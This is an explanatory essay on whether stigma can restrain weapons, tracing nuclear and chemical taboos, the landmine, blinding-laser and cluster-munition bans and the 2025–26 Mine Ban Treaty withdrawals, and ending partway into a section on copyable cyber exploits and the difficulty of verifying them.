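# Can Stigma Constrain Software Capabilities That Are Easy to Copy?

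## What is a stigma against a weapon, and how does it restrain anyone?

A stigma against a weapon is a mark of disgrace that damages a government's standing if it owns, uses or sells the weapon, however useful the weapon is in battle. Campaigners have deliberately built such stigmas, most famously against antipersonnel landmines in the 1990s. Some governments, activists and engineers now hope to do the same with software, such as tools for breaking into phones, programs that let a weapon choose its own targets, and artificial intelligence models that could help someone do great harm. Software is harder to stigmatize. Inspectors can count and destroy landmines, but anyone who holds a program can easily copy it, and the same code often has harmless uses. Whether stigma can still restrain people depends a good deal on how it restrains them in easier cases, which political scientists disagree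 about.

### Norm, stigma and taboo

A norm is a shared standard of proper behavior for actors of a certain kind, such as states, soldiers or doctors. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, stress that a norm, unlike a habit, carries a moral judgment. An army that leaves a gun in the depot because it jams is not following a norm. Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people who recognize one tend to justify their conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the United States, which in the 1990s kept giving reasons why it still needed landmines in South Korea. It would not have needed to give them if it had recognized no norm against landmines.

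Stigma falls on those who break the norm. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in his 1963 book *Stigma*, used the word for an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and clashes with what others expect a person to be. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied the idea to states. She describes how observers label a difference, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and finally strip the marked party of status and treat it worse. She applies the last step strictly, so a published ranking of countries by corruption, which labels them and may even cost them aid, falls short of full stigma in her view. By the same standard, a resolution deploring a weapon is only a label until someone loses an ally, a contract or an invitation because of it.

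Weapons feel no shame, of course. The disgrace has to rub off on whoever uses them, and then it matters how the accused state responds. Adler-Nissen describes three responses:

- It can accept the mark. West Germany did so after 1945, and German leaders worked at it for decades. By 2007, when Poland's prime minister brought up the Poles whom the Nazis had killed during a dispute over European Union votes, other governments scolded Poland for living in the past.
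- It can reject the mark, agreeing that the disgraceful thing is disgraceful and denying that the label fits. When the far-right Freedom Party entered Austria's government in 2000, fourteen EU governments froze bilateral relations. Austrian leaders insisted that they shared Europe's values, and within seven months the fourteen had backed down with the party still in office.
- It can wear the mark with pride, as Cuba did under the American embargo, and try to make the accuser look like the offender.

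A state's response depends on whether it shares the norm behind the accusation and on how powerful it is. Very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming altogether, so it may not work on the countries with the most advanced weapons. Rejecting the accusation does limited harm to a weapons norm, because a government that denies using poison gas concedes that using it would be shameful. Pride is a greater threat to the norm, because a government that is proud of using a weapon makes no such concession.

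A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as nearly unthinkable, whatever the military benefit. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a taboo has developed against the first use of nuclear weapons. She calls it a "bright line" norm because once a state uses even a small nuclear weapon, everyone is in a new world. For her, the taboo is the belief about use, which helps explain the long record of non-use. She grants that the case is impure, since five recognized nuclear states are allowed to hold the weapons and prepare to use them. Part of her argument is that leaders themselves have talked of a taboo since the early 1950s.

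Her history also describes a choice that recurs in every later campaign, between condemning a weapon itself and condemning only certain uses of it. One side held that technology is morally neutral and only its use matters. The other held that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong, and it won, so a small nuclear bomb dropped on a warship far out at sea is condemned just as a bomb on a city is. The stigma in that case attached to a class of weapon, but it could instead attach to a purpose, an act, a target such as a hospital, a seller, or the lack of some safeguard. For software, those may be the only options, because the object itself is so hard to define.

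### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the spread of a norm as a life cycle with three stages. In the first, people they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from and a way of naming the problem that catches on. Because a new norm has to compete with existing ones, they often tie it to something people already accept, which scholars call grafting. The ban on chemical weapons, for instance, drew strength from a much older prohibition on poison.

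Persuasion continues until a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, which Finnemore and Sikkink put at roughly a third of all states at the earliest. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, and then some forty-eight more did so in twenty years. About sixty states supported a landmine ban in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states join. A mine ban achieves little if its members have no mines, so support from France and Britain, which both produced them, mattered beyond adding two states to the total.

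After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm even when nobody at home is pressing them to. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three reasons. Governments want to look legitimate, partly because their citizens judge them by what other countries say, they want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. In the final stage, the norm becomes so ordinary that people stop arguing about it, as almost nobody now argues about whether armies may shoot medics.

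This describes cases that mostly worked and is not a general law. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and no way to predict it. Many norms never tip. Temperance did not, although many of the same people organized the suffrage campaign. Part of the reason may lie in the norms themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear, specific rules tend to do better, as do rules that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm when the chain from cause to injury is short. The harm from a mine that takes off a child's leg fits that description very closely, but the harm from software usually does not.

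### How the norm reaches the person with the weapon

Suppose the norm exists. Something still has to stop a particular government on a particular day, and there are several ways this can happen.

The most familiar way a stigma restrains a state is through its reputation. A state that others regard as a rogue loses trust and credibility, and so loses some of the benefits of dealing with them. A stigma can also work through domestic politics. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to make small nuclear weapons as usable as any other munition while they looked for a way to end the Korean War. *Norms and Deterrence*, a 1996 chapter by Price and Tannenwald, finds that public hostility to nuclear use seems to have preoccupied the two men more than any material obstacle. Neither of them shared the public's view at the time. That October, Dulles said they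 must somehow "remove the taboo", a remark quoted in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*.

Stigma can also influence the people whose cooperation a government needs. Historians often say that the Western Allies and Germany did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War partly because their armies were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald attribute this lack of readiness to legal and moral opposition, which had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. An army can hardly choose a weapon in wartime if nobody has trained with it or planned around it. Suppliers can be pressured too. Finnemore and Sikkink note that environmental activists sometimes bypass the state and lobby companies directly, as they did with McDonald's over its sandwich boxes.

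Finally, a norm can change what officials think a decent state does. During the 1958 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, State Department officials who thought Dulles too keen on tactical nuclear weapons estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. Price and Tannenwald see some reason to believe that the estimates made him less keen. By the 1991 Gulf War, a senior American official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option by saying, "We just don't do things like that."

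Of these routes, reputation and domestic politics work only if somebody finds out about the act. A reluctant officer or engineer, or a leader's own idea of what the country stands for, can prevent an act that nobody else would ever hear of. This difference matters a lot for software, because outsiders may never learn who did what.

### Does non-use prove a taboo?

All of this assumes that the norm itself helps restrain states. A skeptic will say that states avoid certain weapons out of self-interest and give moral reasons afterwards.

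Price and Tannenwald's main evidence against the skeptic is a list of cases in which a state could have used a forbidden weapon without fear of retaliation in kind. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, although Japan posed no threat of gas retaliation there and, even on the most cautious reading of American tests, gas would have been effective. France did not use gas in Indochina or Algeria. For roughly the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and the Taiwan Strait without using them again. In her own article, *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald calls deterrence as an explanation "either wrong or incomplete".

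The rationalist reply comes in several versions. One is that deterrence worked where it mattered most, since the Allies and Germany each warned the other against using gas. Price and Tannenwald accept this, but ask why the two sides feared gas in return so much more than firebombing, which both carried out. In their view, something had already set gas apart. Another version is that the weapons were not much use. Price and Tannenwald reply that gas would have been very useful at Dunkirk and in the Normandy landings, and that the argument is circular, since it treats the fact that nobody used the weapon as proof that it was useless, and its uselessness as the reason nobody used it. A third version is that no nuclear power has yet faced a crisis desperate enough to test the norm. They partly concede this, but note that American leaders in the 1950s considered using nuclear weapons over stakes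 far short of survival, which would be hard to imagine now.

The most damaging reply is that a state might hold back against a weak enemy because using the weapon once would make it easier for others to use it later. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, builds on a similar idea. He argues that taboos forbid even discussing a breach, while nuclear states have written strategies for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He prefers to call non-use a tradition, which states keep because breaking it would damage their reputations, and which they can change under enough pressure. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) likewise found only a weak aversion to nuclear use in surveys of the American public, and the people who did object seemed to worry mostly about precedent. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, write that scholars still debate whether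 the taboo exists at all.

Price and Tannenwald's list seems to show that fear of immediate retaliation cannot fully explain non-use. It does not show that moral revulsion explains the rest, because fear of setting a precedent would produce much the same list. They claim only that the taboos were necessary for the pattern of non-use, not that they were sufficient, and they admit that they did not study weapons that failed to attract a taboo. Moral revulsion and fear of precedent are also hard to separate, because fear of setting a precedent makes sense only if someone has already drawn a line that everyone can see.

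In practice, the motive for restraint matters most when the technology changes, because a stigma based on a weapon's harmful effects is vulnerable to anyone who can promise a cleaner version. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, object that the usual debate between "rational" and "normative" explanations lumps together motives that have different implications. If states have held back because nuclear war is so costly or kills so many bystanders, a small, accurate nuclear weapon that would kill few civilians could lead states to use it, but it would change nothing if they have held back because nuclear weapons are abhorrent in themselves. Much would also depend on who wins the argument over how the norm applies, since Goddard and Larkin see norms as continually contested.

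### When somebody breaks the norm

Many scholars of norms hold that a violation does not by itself show that a norm has failed. Following a 1986 article by Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie, they look at how the violator justifies the act and how everyone else responds. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, applied this to the large gas attack in Syria that year. Both sides in the civil war denied using gas, much of the world condemned the attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under pressure. Price concluded that the attack had strengthened the taboo. He contrasted it with Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, which governments had largely let pass, and with torture, where he thought American conduct had done more harm because other governments might well copy it. He was writing within months of the attack, before further gas attacks in Syria cast doubt on his conclusion.

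Scholars disagree about whose reaction to a breach should count. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the same scholarly blog, argues that the case for American practice having weakened the norm against torture relied too heavily on the apathy of the American public. It treats the reactions of other states as a better indicator. Courts and expert committees can matter as well, because their judgments on a breach can make the rule clearer. Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* shows how European human rights bodies arrived at a legal definition of torture in the 1960s and 1970s by ruling on the conduct of Greece and the United Kingdom.

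It is harder to say how often norms die. Lesch and Lisbeth Zimmermann note in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) that assessments of a norm's strength vary widely with the theory behind them. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, think that reports of norm death are wrong. Panke and Petersohn are less optimistic. They think a norm is likely to die when its challengers are stronger than its defenders, the norm is precise, and its environment is changing. A precise rule breaks because it leaves no room for reinterpretation, but precision also helps a norm spread. Rules about software also have to operate in an environment that changes very quickly.

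### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish a stigma that restrains people from one that only leads to speeches. They apply to software as well as to poison gas.

Realists suspect that states ban only useless weapons, so restraint is good evidence that a stigma works only when the state thought the weapon was worth having. American restraint in the Pacific meets this condition. A promise not to use a capability is very weak evidence if whoever makes it lacks the capability or doesn't want it.

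When violators hide or deny their use of a weapon, that can be evidence of a stigma against it. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then its leaders endorsed the general ban and pleaded self-defense. A public denial or excuse is stronger evidence than secrecy, because the speaker is accepting the standard. Secrecy alone is weak evidence, particularly in espionage, where people routinely hide everything.

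Punishment by third parties is better evidence of a stigma than complaints from victims, who complain about every weapon. When a government or company with no direct stake cuts off trade, refuses a visa or drops a customer, the target loses status. Without that loss, Adler-Nissen sees only labeling.

The hardest test of a stigma is whether it still restrains people when need is high, and few norms have been clearly tested this way. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, reads the episode as evidence that a taboo can lose its hold on an individual when it conflicts with another norm that person takes seriously. The United States did not use gas, but Japan surrendered within months, and nobody can say how much longer the restraint would have lasted.

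## How were landmines and cluster munitions stigmatized, and has it lasted?

The modern method of stigmatizing weapons began with antipersonnel landmines. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes the landmine campaign as the success that later humanitarian disarmament campaigns drew on. The landmine ban is now being tested in a way few rules about weapons have been, because states that had followed it feel in real danger. Five countries that border Russia left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

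### Making an ordinary weapon shameful

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that a person sets off by stepping on or touching it. When these mines first appeared on nineteenth-century battlefields, critics called them barbarous and cowardly, but armies got used to them. By the 1980s officers generally regarded mines as lawful, defensive and indispensable, and campaigners had to change those beliefs.

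The campaign against landmines began when three small organizations with experience in mined areas, Asia Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the Women's Commission for Refugee Women and Children, published reports and appeals. In 1992 Human Rights Watch and others founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to more than a thousand groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which normally works through quiet diplomacy, joined a public campaign for the first time.

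Much of the early work was counting casualties. Researchers used data from field hospitals to give governments their first clear idea of how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs of people who had lost limbs made the figures concrete. Campaigners also added up what mines cost a country after a war, including clearing the fields, losing the use of farmland in the meantime, and caring for decades for survivors who often cannot earn a living. Princess Diana drew cameras to the subject, and in 1997 a giant chair with a broken leg went up outside the United Nations in Geneva.

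The claim that mines mostly hurt civilians was central to the campaign because the laws of war already required armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Some scholars think the campaign pressed this claim despite contrary data. Later figures support the campaigners. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* puts the historical share of civilians among mine victims at 80 to 90 percent. Such figures include people who stepped on a mine long after the fighting stopped, which may explain part of the disagreement.

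Campaigners grafted mines onto the rule against indiscriminate attacks and also onto the norm against weapons of mass destruction. Most governments already treated those weapons as unusable because they threaten large numbers of people, kill soldiers and civilians alike, and are hard to control after release. Campaigners argued that mines do the same things slowly, so governments should ban them outright, as they had banned poison gas, instead of negotiating over how to use them responsibly.

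Campaigners also argued that mines were not very useful. Studies of past wars found that mines had limited value in attack and had made next to no difference to the outcome. This argument probably made the ban easier for generals to accept, but a government that gives up mines for this reason may well reconsider when a threat grows. It would have little reason to do so if it had given them up because they are vile. In 1997 no government had to say which reason had persuaded it. The Cold War had ended, European governments worried less about invasion, and diplomats had begun to talk about the security of individuals as well as borders.

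The International Campaign to Ban Landmines put pressure on particular governments partly by publishing lists. During a 1995–96 conference that reviewed the existing rules on mines, it named the governments that opposed a ban and those that supported one. Praise may have done more than blame at this early stage, since several governments wanted to lead. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, and Belgium became the first country to ban them at home. Each such step made the holdouts look more out of line. Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, treats the campaign as a hard case for the idea that private groups can teach states what their interests are, because scholars had mostly found such influence outside military affairs.

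### Getting around the consensus rule

The obvious place to negotiate a ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which governments restrict weapons they consider inhumane or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and the governments that relied most on mines would not give them up. The review conference amended the rules but kept mines legal. The amended rules set different limits for antitank and antipersonnel mines, and for "dumb" mines, which stay live indefinitely, and "smart" mines, which are supposed to destroy or disable themselves.

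That result persuaded several governments to negotiate elsewhere. In October 1996 Canada held a strategy meeting in Ottawa with fifty states. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In the negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, only governments that openly supported a ban had full voting rights, while everyone else could observe. A two-thirds majority could settle disputes. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not sign.

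On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, and they may not attach reservations. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign for the ban and shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with it, saw the treaty as proof that governments and private groups need not be adversaries. *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace* gives much of the credit to small and middle powers.

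When only supporters write a treaty, they can make it strict, but the countries most attached to the weapon stay out. The organizers were in effect betting that the stigma would affect those countries anyway.

Supporters of other bans have since faced the same choice. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, accuses Russia of abusing the CCW's consensus rule to block progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons.

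### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

A ban is possible under the consensus rule. In October 1995, two years before Ottawa, the CCW's members banned blinding lasers. Militaries in about thirty countries had taken an interest in lasers since the mid-1960s, and they used them for measuring distance, guiding munitions and training. A strong enough beam can also destroy a tank's sensors or its crew's eyes. Some people defended blinding soldiers as more humane than killing them.

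Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for a ban on blinding weapons in 1986, and the Red Cross joined them in 1989. Over the next two years it brought experts together four times to discuss how the lasers worked, what blindness does to a person's body and mind, and what the law said, and it did not try to rouse the public or shame anyone. The experts backed a ban. They described sudden, permanent blindness that neither surgery nor a prosthesis could relieve. Most people know someone who is blind and can imagine losing their own sight, so the weapon was easy to fear even though hardly anyone had seen it.

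The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers, then adopted its own policy against using them and became a leading supporter of a ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and their version won, so armies kept all their other lasers. Of the three bans, this one comes closest to the problem of software, because the underlying technology stayed in lawful use everywhere and the stigma attached only to devices designed for one purpose. It is weaker evidence of restraint than the landmine ban, though, because no army depended on the few variants that had reached the battlefield.

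A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to go off on landing, and children, farmers and returning refugees set them off later. Cluster munitions had been in use for decades when campaigners began calling them "de facto landmines". This extended the stigma against landmines, then barely a decade old, to cluster munitions.

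Campaigners against cluster munitions also copied the procedure used to ban landmines. The CCW again failed to agree on a ban, so Norway led a separate negotiation, known as the Oslo Process. As in the landmine talks, a two-thirds majority could decide if consensus failed. Delegates adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on May 30, 2008. The United States had fought two large wars since 2001, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic cites the treaty as proof that campaigns can succeed in tense times.

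### What the three weapons had in common

The three weapons had more in common than the campaigns against them did. The campaigns used quite different methods: one was very public, one was almost private, and the third took much of its argument from the first.

| Feature | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable object | A charge that its victim sets off | A laser designed to blind | A container full of small explosives |
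| Characteristic injury | A lost foot or leg | Permanent loss of sight | Wounds from unexploded submunitions, often long after the attack |
| Stockpile that inspectors can count and destroy | Yes, in the millions | Very small, since the ban came early | Yes |
| Bright line | No use under any circumstances | No use or transfer | No use under any circumstances |
| Substitutes | Antitank mines, and charges that a soldier sets off | Ordinary weapons, and lasers for aiming and measuring | Munitions with a single warhead |

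Mines had nearly all of these features for a century while armies used them without qualms, so the features alone do not produce a stigma. Somebody influential also has to take up the cause. Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross have acted as gatekeepers, and a weapon they ignore rarely gets onto any government's agenda. They largely passed over depleted uranium ammunition, and no ban process followed. Most of what scholars know about stigma comes from campaigns that succeeded, so it is hard to say how many recognizable, gruesome weapons never became stigmatized.

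It is easier to say how the features help campaigners. A doctor can usually identify the weapon from the injury, so campaigners can use a photograph to condemn it. If substitutes exist, a general can agree to a ban without admitting to a gap in the country's defenses. Outsiders can also check stockpiles. Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, stated in its *Major Findings* (2025) that 94 member countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. It also named the two members that had missed their deadlines, Greece in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and listed 62 that still kept some mines for training and research, including Bangladesh and Finland with more than 12,000 each. Nobody could compile such a list for a piece of code, and most of the other checks would also fail for autonomous weapons, which can look identical to remotely operated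 ones.

### Did countries outside the treaty change?

The United States is the best test of the stigma because it has plenty of mines, never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and has always maintained that it needs mines in Korea. Even so, it stopped making new ones and became the world's largest funder of mine clearance. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used mines only once after the treaty took effect, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024.

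In 2014 the Obama administration went further and announced that it would adopt almost all of the ban, despite long-standing opposition from the military and in Congress. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, attributes this to "rhetorical entrapment", in which critics exploit the gap between what a government says and what it does. An administration that professes concern for civilians has to justify its mines, and each justification commits it a little further. On this account, the treaty's supporters could change American policy without an American signature, as long as officials kept responding to their criticism.

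A skeptic can fairly say that the United States had other weapons for most of what mines do, and that the 2014 policy made an exception for Korea, the one place where officials thought mines were needed. The restraint therefore never required giving up much, and presidents could drop it. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced it would send mines to Ukraine as a limited exception. On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive 2022 policy in a memo that removed the geographic limits and let commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans like any others. A quarter-century of near-total restraint shaped American policy but did not become a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, since an official could undo it with a memo.

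In 2025, Landmine Monitor listed twelve countries outside the treaty that make mines or have not promised to stop. It reported that only four, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Russia and Myanmar have used mines on a large scale, and Iran and North Korea have laid them along their borders.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty still tend to deny laying mines when accused. In July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their disputed border. Cambodia denied it, and neither government argued that laying mines would have been acceptable.

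### The withdrawals

On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty. In the *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (Polish Ministry of National Defence, 2025), they wrote that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They also meant the withdrawal to signal that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. They promised to keep to humanitarian law, including the protection of civilians. Finland's prime minister made a similar announcement in April.

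The Baltic states sent their formal withdrawal notices on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. Each notice took effect after six months, with Poland's the last on February 20, 2026. Abramson calls this the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce new mines.

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. That month, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said his country was considering leaving too (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Pressure on the treaty has continued, and Yusupov (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, notes new threats that countries will buy or spread cluster munitions.

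Ukraine instead notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it had suspended the treaty's operation. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Parliament Approves Suspension of Ottawa Treaty*, 299 members of parliament supported the suspension, which lasts until Russia's armed aggression has completely ended. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used mines extensively since 2014 and has gained an "asymmetric advantage" from their mass use since 2022. The ministry bases its legal argument on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state out of a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances.

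Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) rejects that argument. The organization's lawyers say that the Vienna rule does not apply during armed conflict, and that a promise covering all circumstances must cover war, when civilians need it most. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines added that a suspension could amount to a reservation, which the treaty forbids. Ukraine could not free itself by withdrawing either, because a member at war stays bound until the fighting ends.

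At their meeting in Geneva in December 2025, treaty members responded much more firmly to Ukraine's suspension than to the five withdrawals. In the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), they "noted with regret" that five states had decided to leave and acknowledged that these states were exercising their national sovereignty, but affirmed that the convention does not allow any member to suspend it. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland had sent formal objections to the suspension to the United Nations, and Ireland had objected to Ukraine directly. Ukraine did not attend. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording on the withdrawals was too weak.

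The difference makes sense if members cared more about the rule than about how many states belonged to the treaty. A state that withdraws with proper notice leaves the rule unchanged for the other members. Accepting a wartime suspension would have let any member set the ban aside during war, when it is meant to apply. PAX's *Joint Statement on Ukraine's Unlawful Suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty*, issued with several other campaign groups, warned that the precedent could weaken respect for all humanitarian law in wartime.

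### How many people are mines hurting?

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2026*, published on November 24, recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 10 percent. About 84 percent of the casualties were civilians, and half of those civilians were children. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The Mine Ban Treaty now binds 162 countries, after Lebanon joined and five countries left.

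The withdrawals cannot explain those figures, because the first three took effect only in the last week of December 2025. Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, 1,891, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), but that was fewer than the 2,029 recorded there in 2024. Casualties in Syria rose from 1,015 to 1,602, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase. Civilians were returning home after the Assad government fell, and many of the explosives they found had been in the ground for years.

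The figures are better evidence about countries that the stigma never reached. Myanmar's army and its opponents both lay mines widely, and neither has much reputation to protect with the governments that do the shaming. Armed groups in a dozen countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, also laid mines in the latest period. Most of those countries belong to the treaty, but the groups did not sign it, and many build their own mines. Improvised mines caused more casualties in 2024 than any other kind of explosive. A stigma that works by embarrassing governments and stopping factory production has little effect on a fighter who can make the weapon at home. This problem will be worse with software, because copying a program takes even less skill than wiring a mine.

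The record on cluster munitions is no better. According to MAG, the latest count in the campaign's sister report on those weapons showed that casualties had risen by almost 240 percent.

### A stigma under threat

The five withdrawals are the hardest test the landmine stigma has faced, and it failed to restrain those five governments. They gave up mines when an invasion seemed remote and wanted them back when it no longer did. This is roughly what a realist would have predicted, and it suggests that the argument that mines have little military value had influenced these governments more than campaigners hoped.

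Campaigners still dispute the military value of landmines. "No war is won with a weapon that primarily harms the civilian population," said Rune Dale-Andresen of Norwegian People's Aid. That argument seems too quick, because a minefield can slow an attack without winning a war. Ukraine's government, which has spent years fighting through Russian mines, clearly thinks they matter, though it is also an interested party because it wants to use them itself.

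Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic advises campaigners to point out that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument has less force in Estonia's case, because Russia never joined the mine ban treaty, so Estonia's membership did not keep Russia from having mines.

But threat alone does not explain which countries left. Six NATO countries border Russia, and one, Norway, stayed in the treaty and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. Norway's border with Russia is short, but the country had also led the campaign against cluster munitions, so leaving would have embarrassed it more than leaving embarrassed Poland. Lebanon joined during the same period, despite a recent war on its own soil. A government's view of itself and how publicly it has committed to the norm seem to make some difference even when danger is close.

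The states that left also acted as if they still felt some of the stigma. The four ministers wrote of "new weapons systems and solutions" and did not say that they intended to lay antipersonnel mines. The states left by the legal route and promised to protect civilians, which in Adler-Nissen's terms is closer to rejecting the label than to taking pride in it. Ukraine made a legal argument that let it remain a member, although Landmine Monitor's researchers have found that it is already using mines. Secrecy was not much of an option for the five states that left, because a minefield deters an invader only if the invader knows it may be there.

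The stigma looks weakest in third-party punishment. The ministers thanked their allies for their understanding, which the allies mostly showed. All five countries remain members of NATO and the European Union in good standing, though most other members of both belong to the treaty. By Adler-Nissen's standard, a note of regret is only a label. The United States does not seem to have faced noticeable consequences for sending mines to Ukraine either. By 2025, governments that might have shunned Poland in 1999 were relying on it to defend NATO's eastern border.

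Some of the decline may also come from neglect. A stigma needs people to keep repeating why the weapon is shameful, and the clinic reports that global funding for humanitarian work fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025. The campaigners it interviewed had less money for research and for bringing survivors, who are often the most persuasive speakers, to conferences. They also found a frightened public more willing to accept national security arguments. One recalled older colleagues explaining the setbacks by saying that the movement comes in waves.

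Panke and Petersohn's warning about precise norms fits the landmine case in one respect, because a member that wants an exception to "never under any circumstances" has to leave the treaty or break it openly. That precision also made the departures visible. If the treaty had asked only for responsible use of mines, five governments could have gone back to using them without withdrawing, and there would have been no withdrawals to regret in Geneva. The next evidence will come if Finland, Lithuania or Poland lays a minefield and other governments have to decide whether to keep accepting the explanation.

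## What changes when the capability is software that can be copied?

The bans on mines, blinding lasers and cluster munitions all concerned physical objects that factories make and inspectors can destroy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check, lists four conditions that favor arms control: a clear line between forbidden and permitted weapons, a weapon that seems more horrible than useful, a way to check compliance, and a small number of states that have to agree. When anyone can copy a capability, the line becomes less clear, compliance becomes very hard to check, and more parties have to agree.

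### Copying, counting and deleting

A program for attacking computers usually has two parts. Lin, in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, calls them penetration, which gets the program into a system through a flaw, and the payload, which acts once inside, for example by stealing files, wiping disks or damaging a machine. Engineers call code that takes advantage of a flaw an exploit.

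Copying an exploit costs almost nothing, and the original holder can go on using it, whereas an army loses the mines that a thief takes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 exploits for iPhones running software released between 2019 and 2023. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using the kit against a few chosen people. By that summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. The group at Google does not know how the kit changed hands but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

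Attackers also hand over their code by using it. A mine destroys itself when it goes off, while a program often survives on the victim's machines, where the victim can study it. Stuxnet, which destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, was the most sophisticated such program of its day, yet a handful of researchers at private firms reverse-engineered it more or less in their spare time. *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model* (Reinhold and Reuter) describes how EternalBlue, an exploit originally held by the US National Security Agency, later turned up in NotPetya, a destructive program that also did economic damage to American factories.

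Nobody outside a government can count its stockpile of exploits. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* divides the problem into finding out the initial size of an arsenal and later checking that its owner keeps to an agreement. Governments resist both because inspectors would learn about their tools and the gaps in their defenses. Showing a rival an exploit also largely destroys its value, since the rival can fix the flaw or use the exploit itself.

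*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a way around this. Governments would enter coded descriptions of the exploits they hold into a shared system, which uses cryptography to find the ones that appear in more than one stockpile without revealing the rest. A state that learns its rival holds the same exploit has good reason to get the flaw fixed rather than keep it secret. The designers built a prototype but admit that several states acting together could cheat it. It could also cover only the exploits that governments chose to enter.

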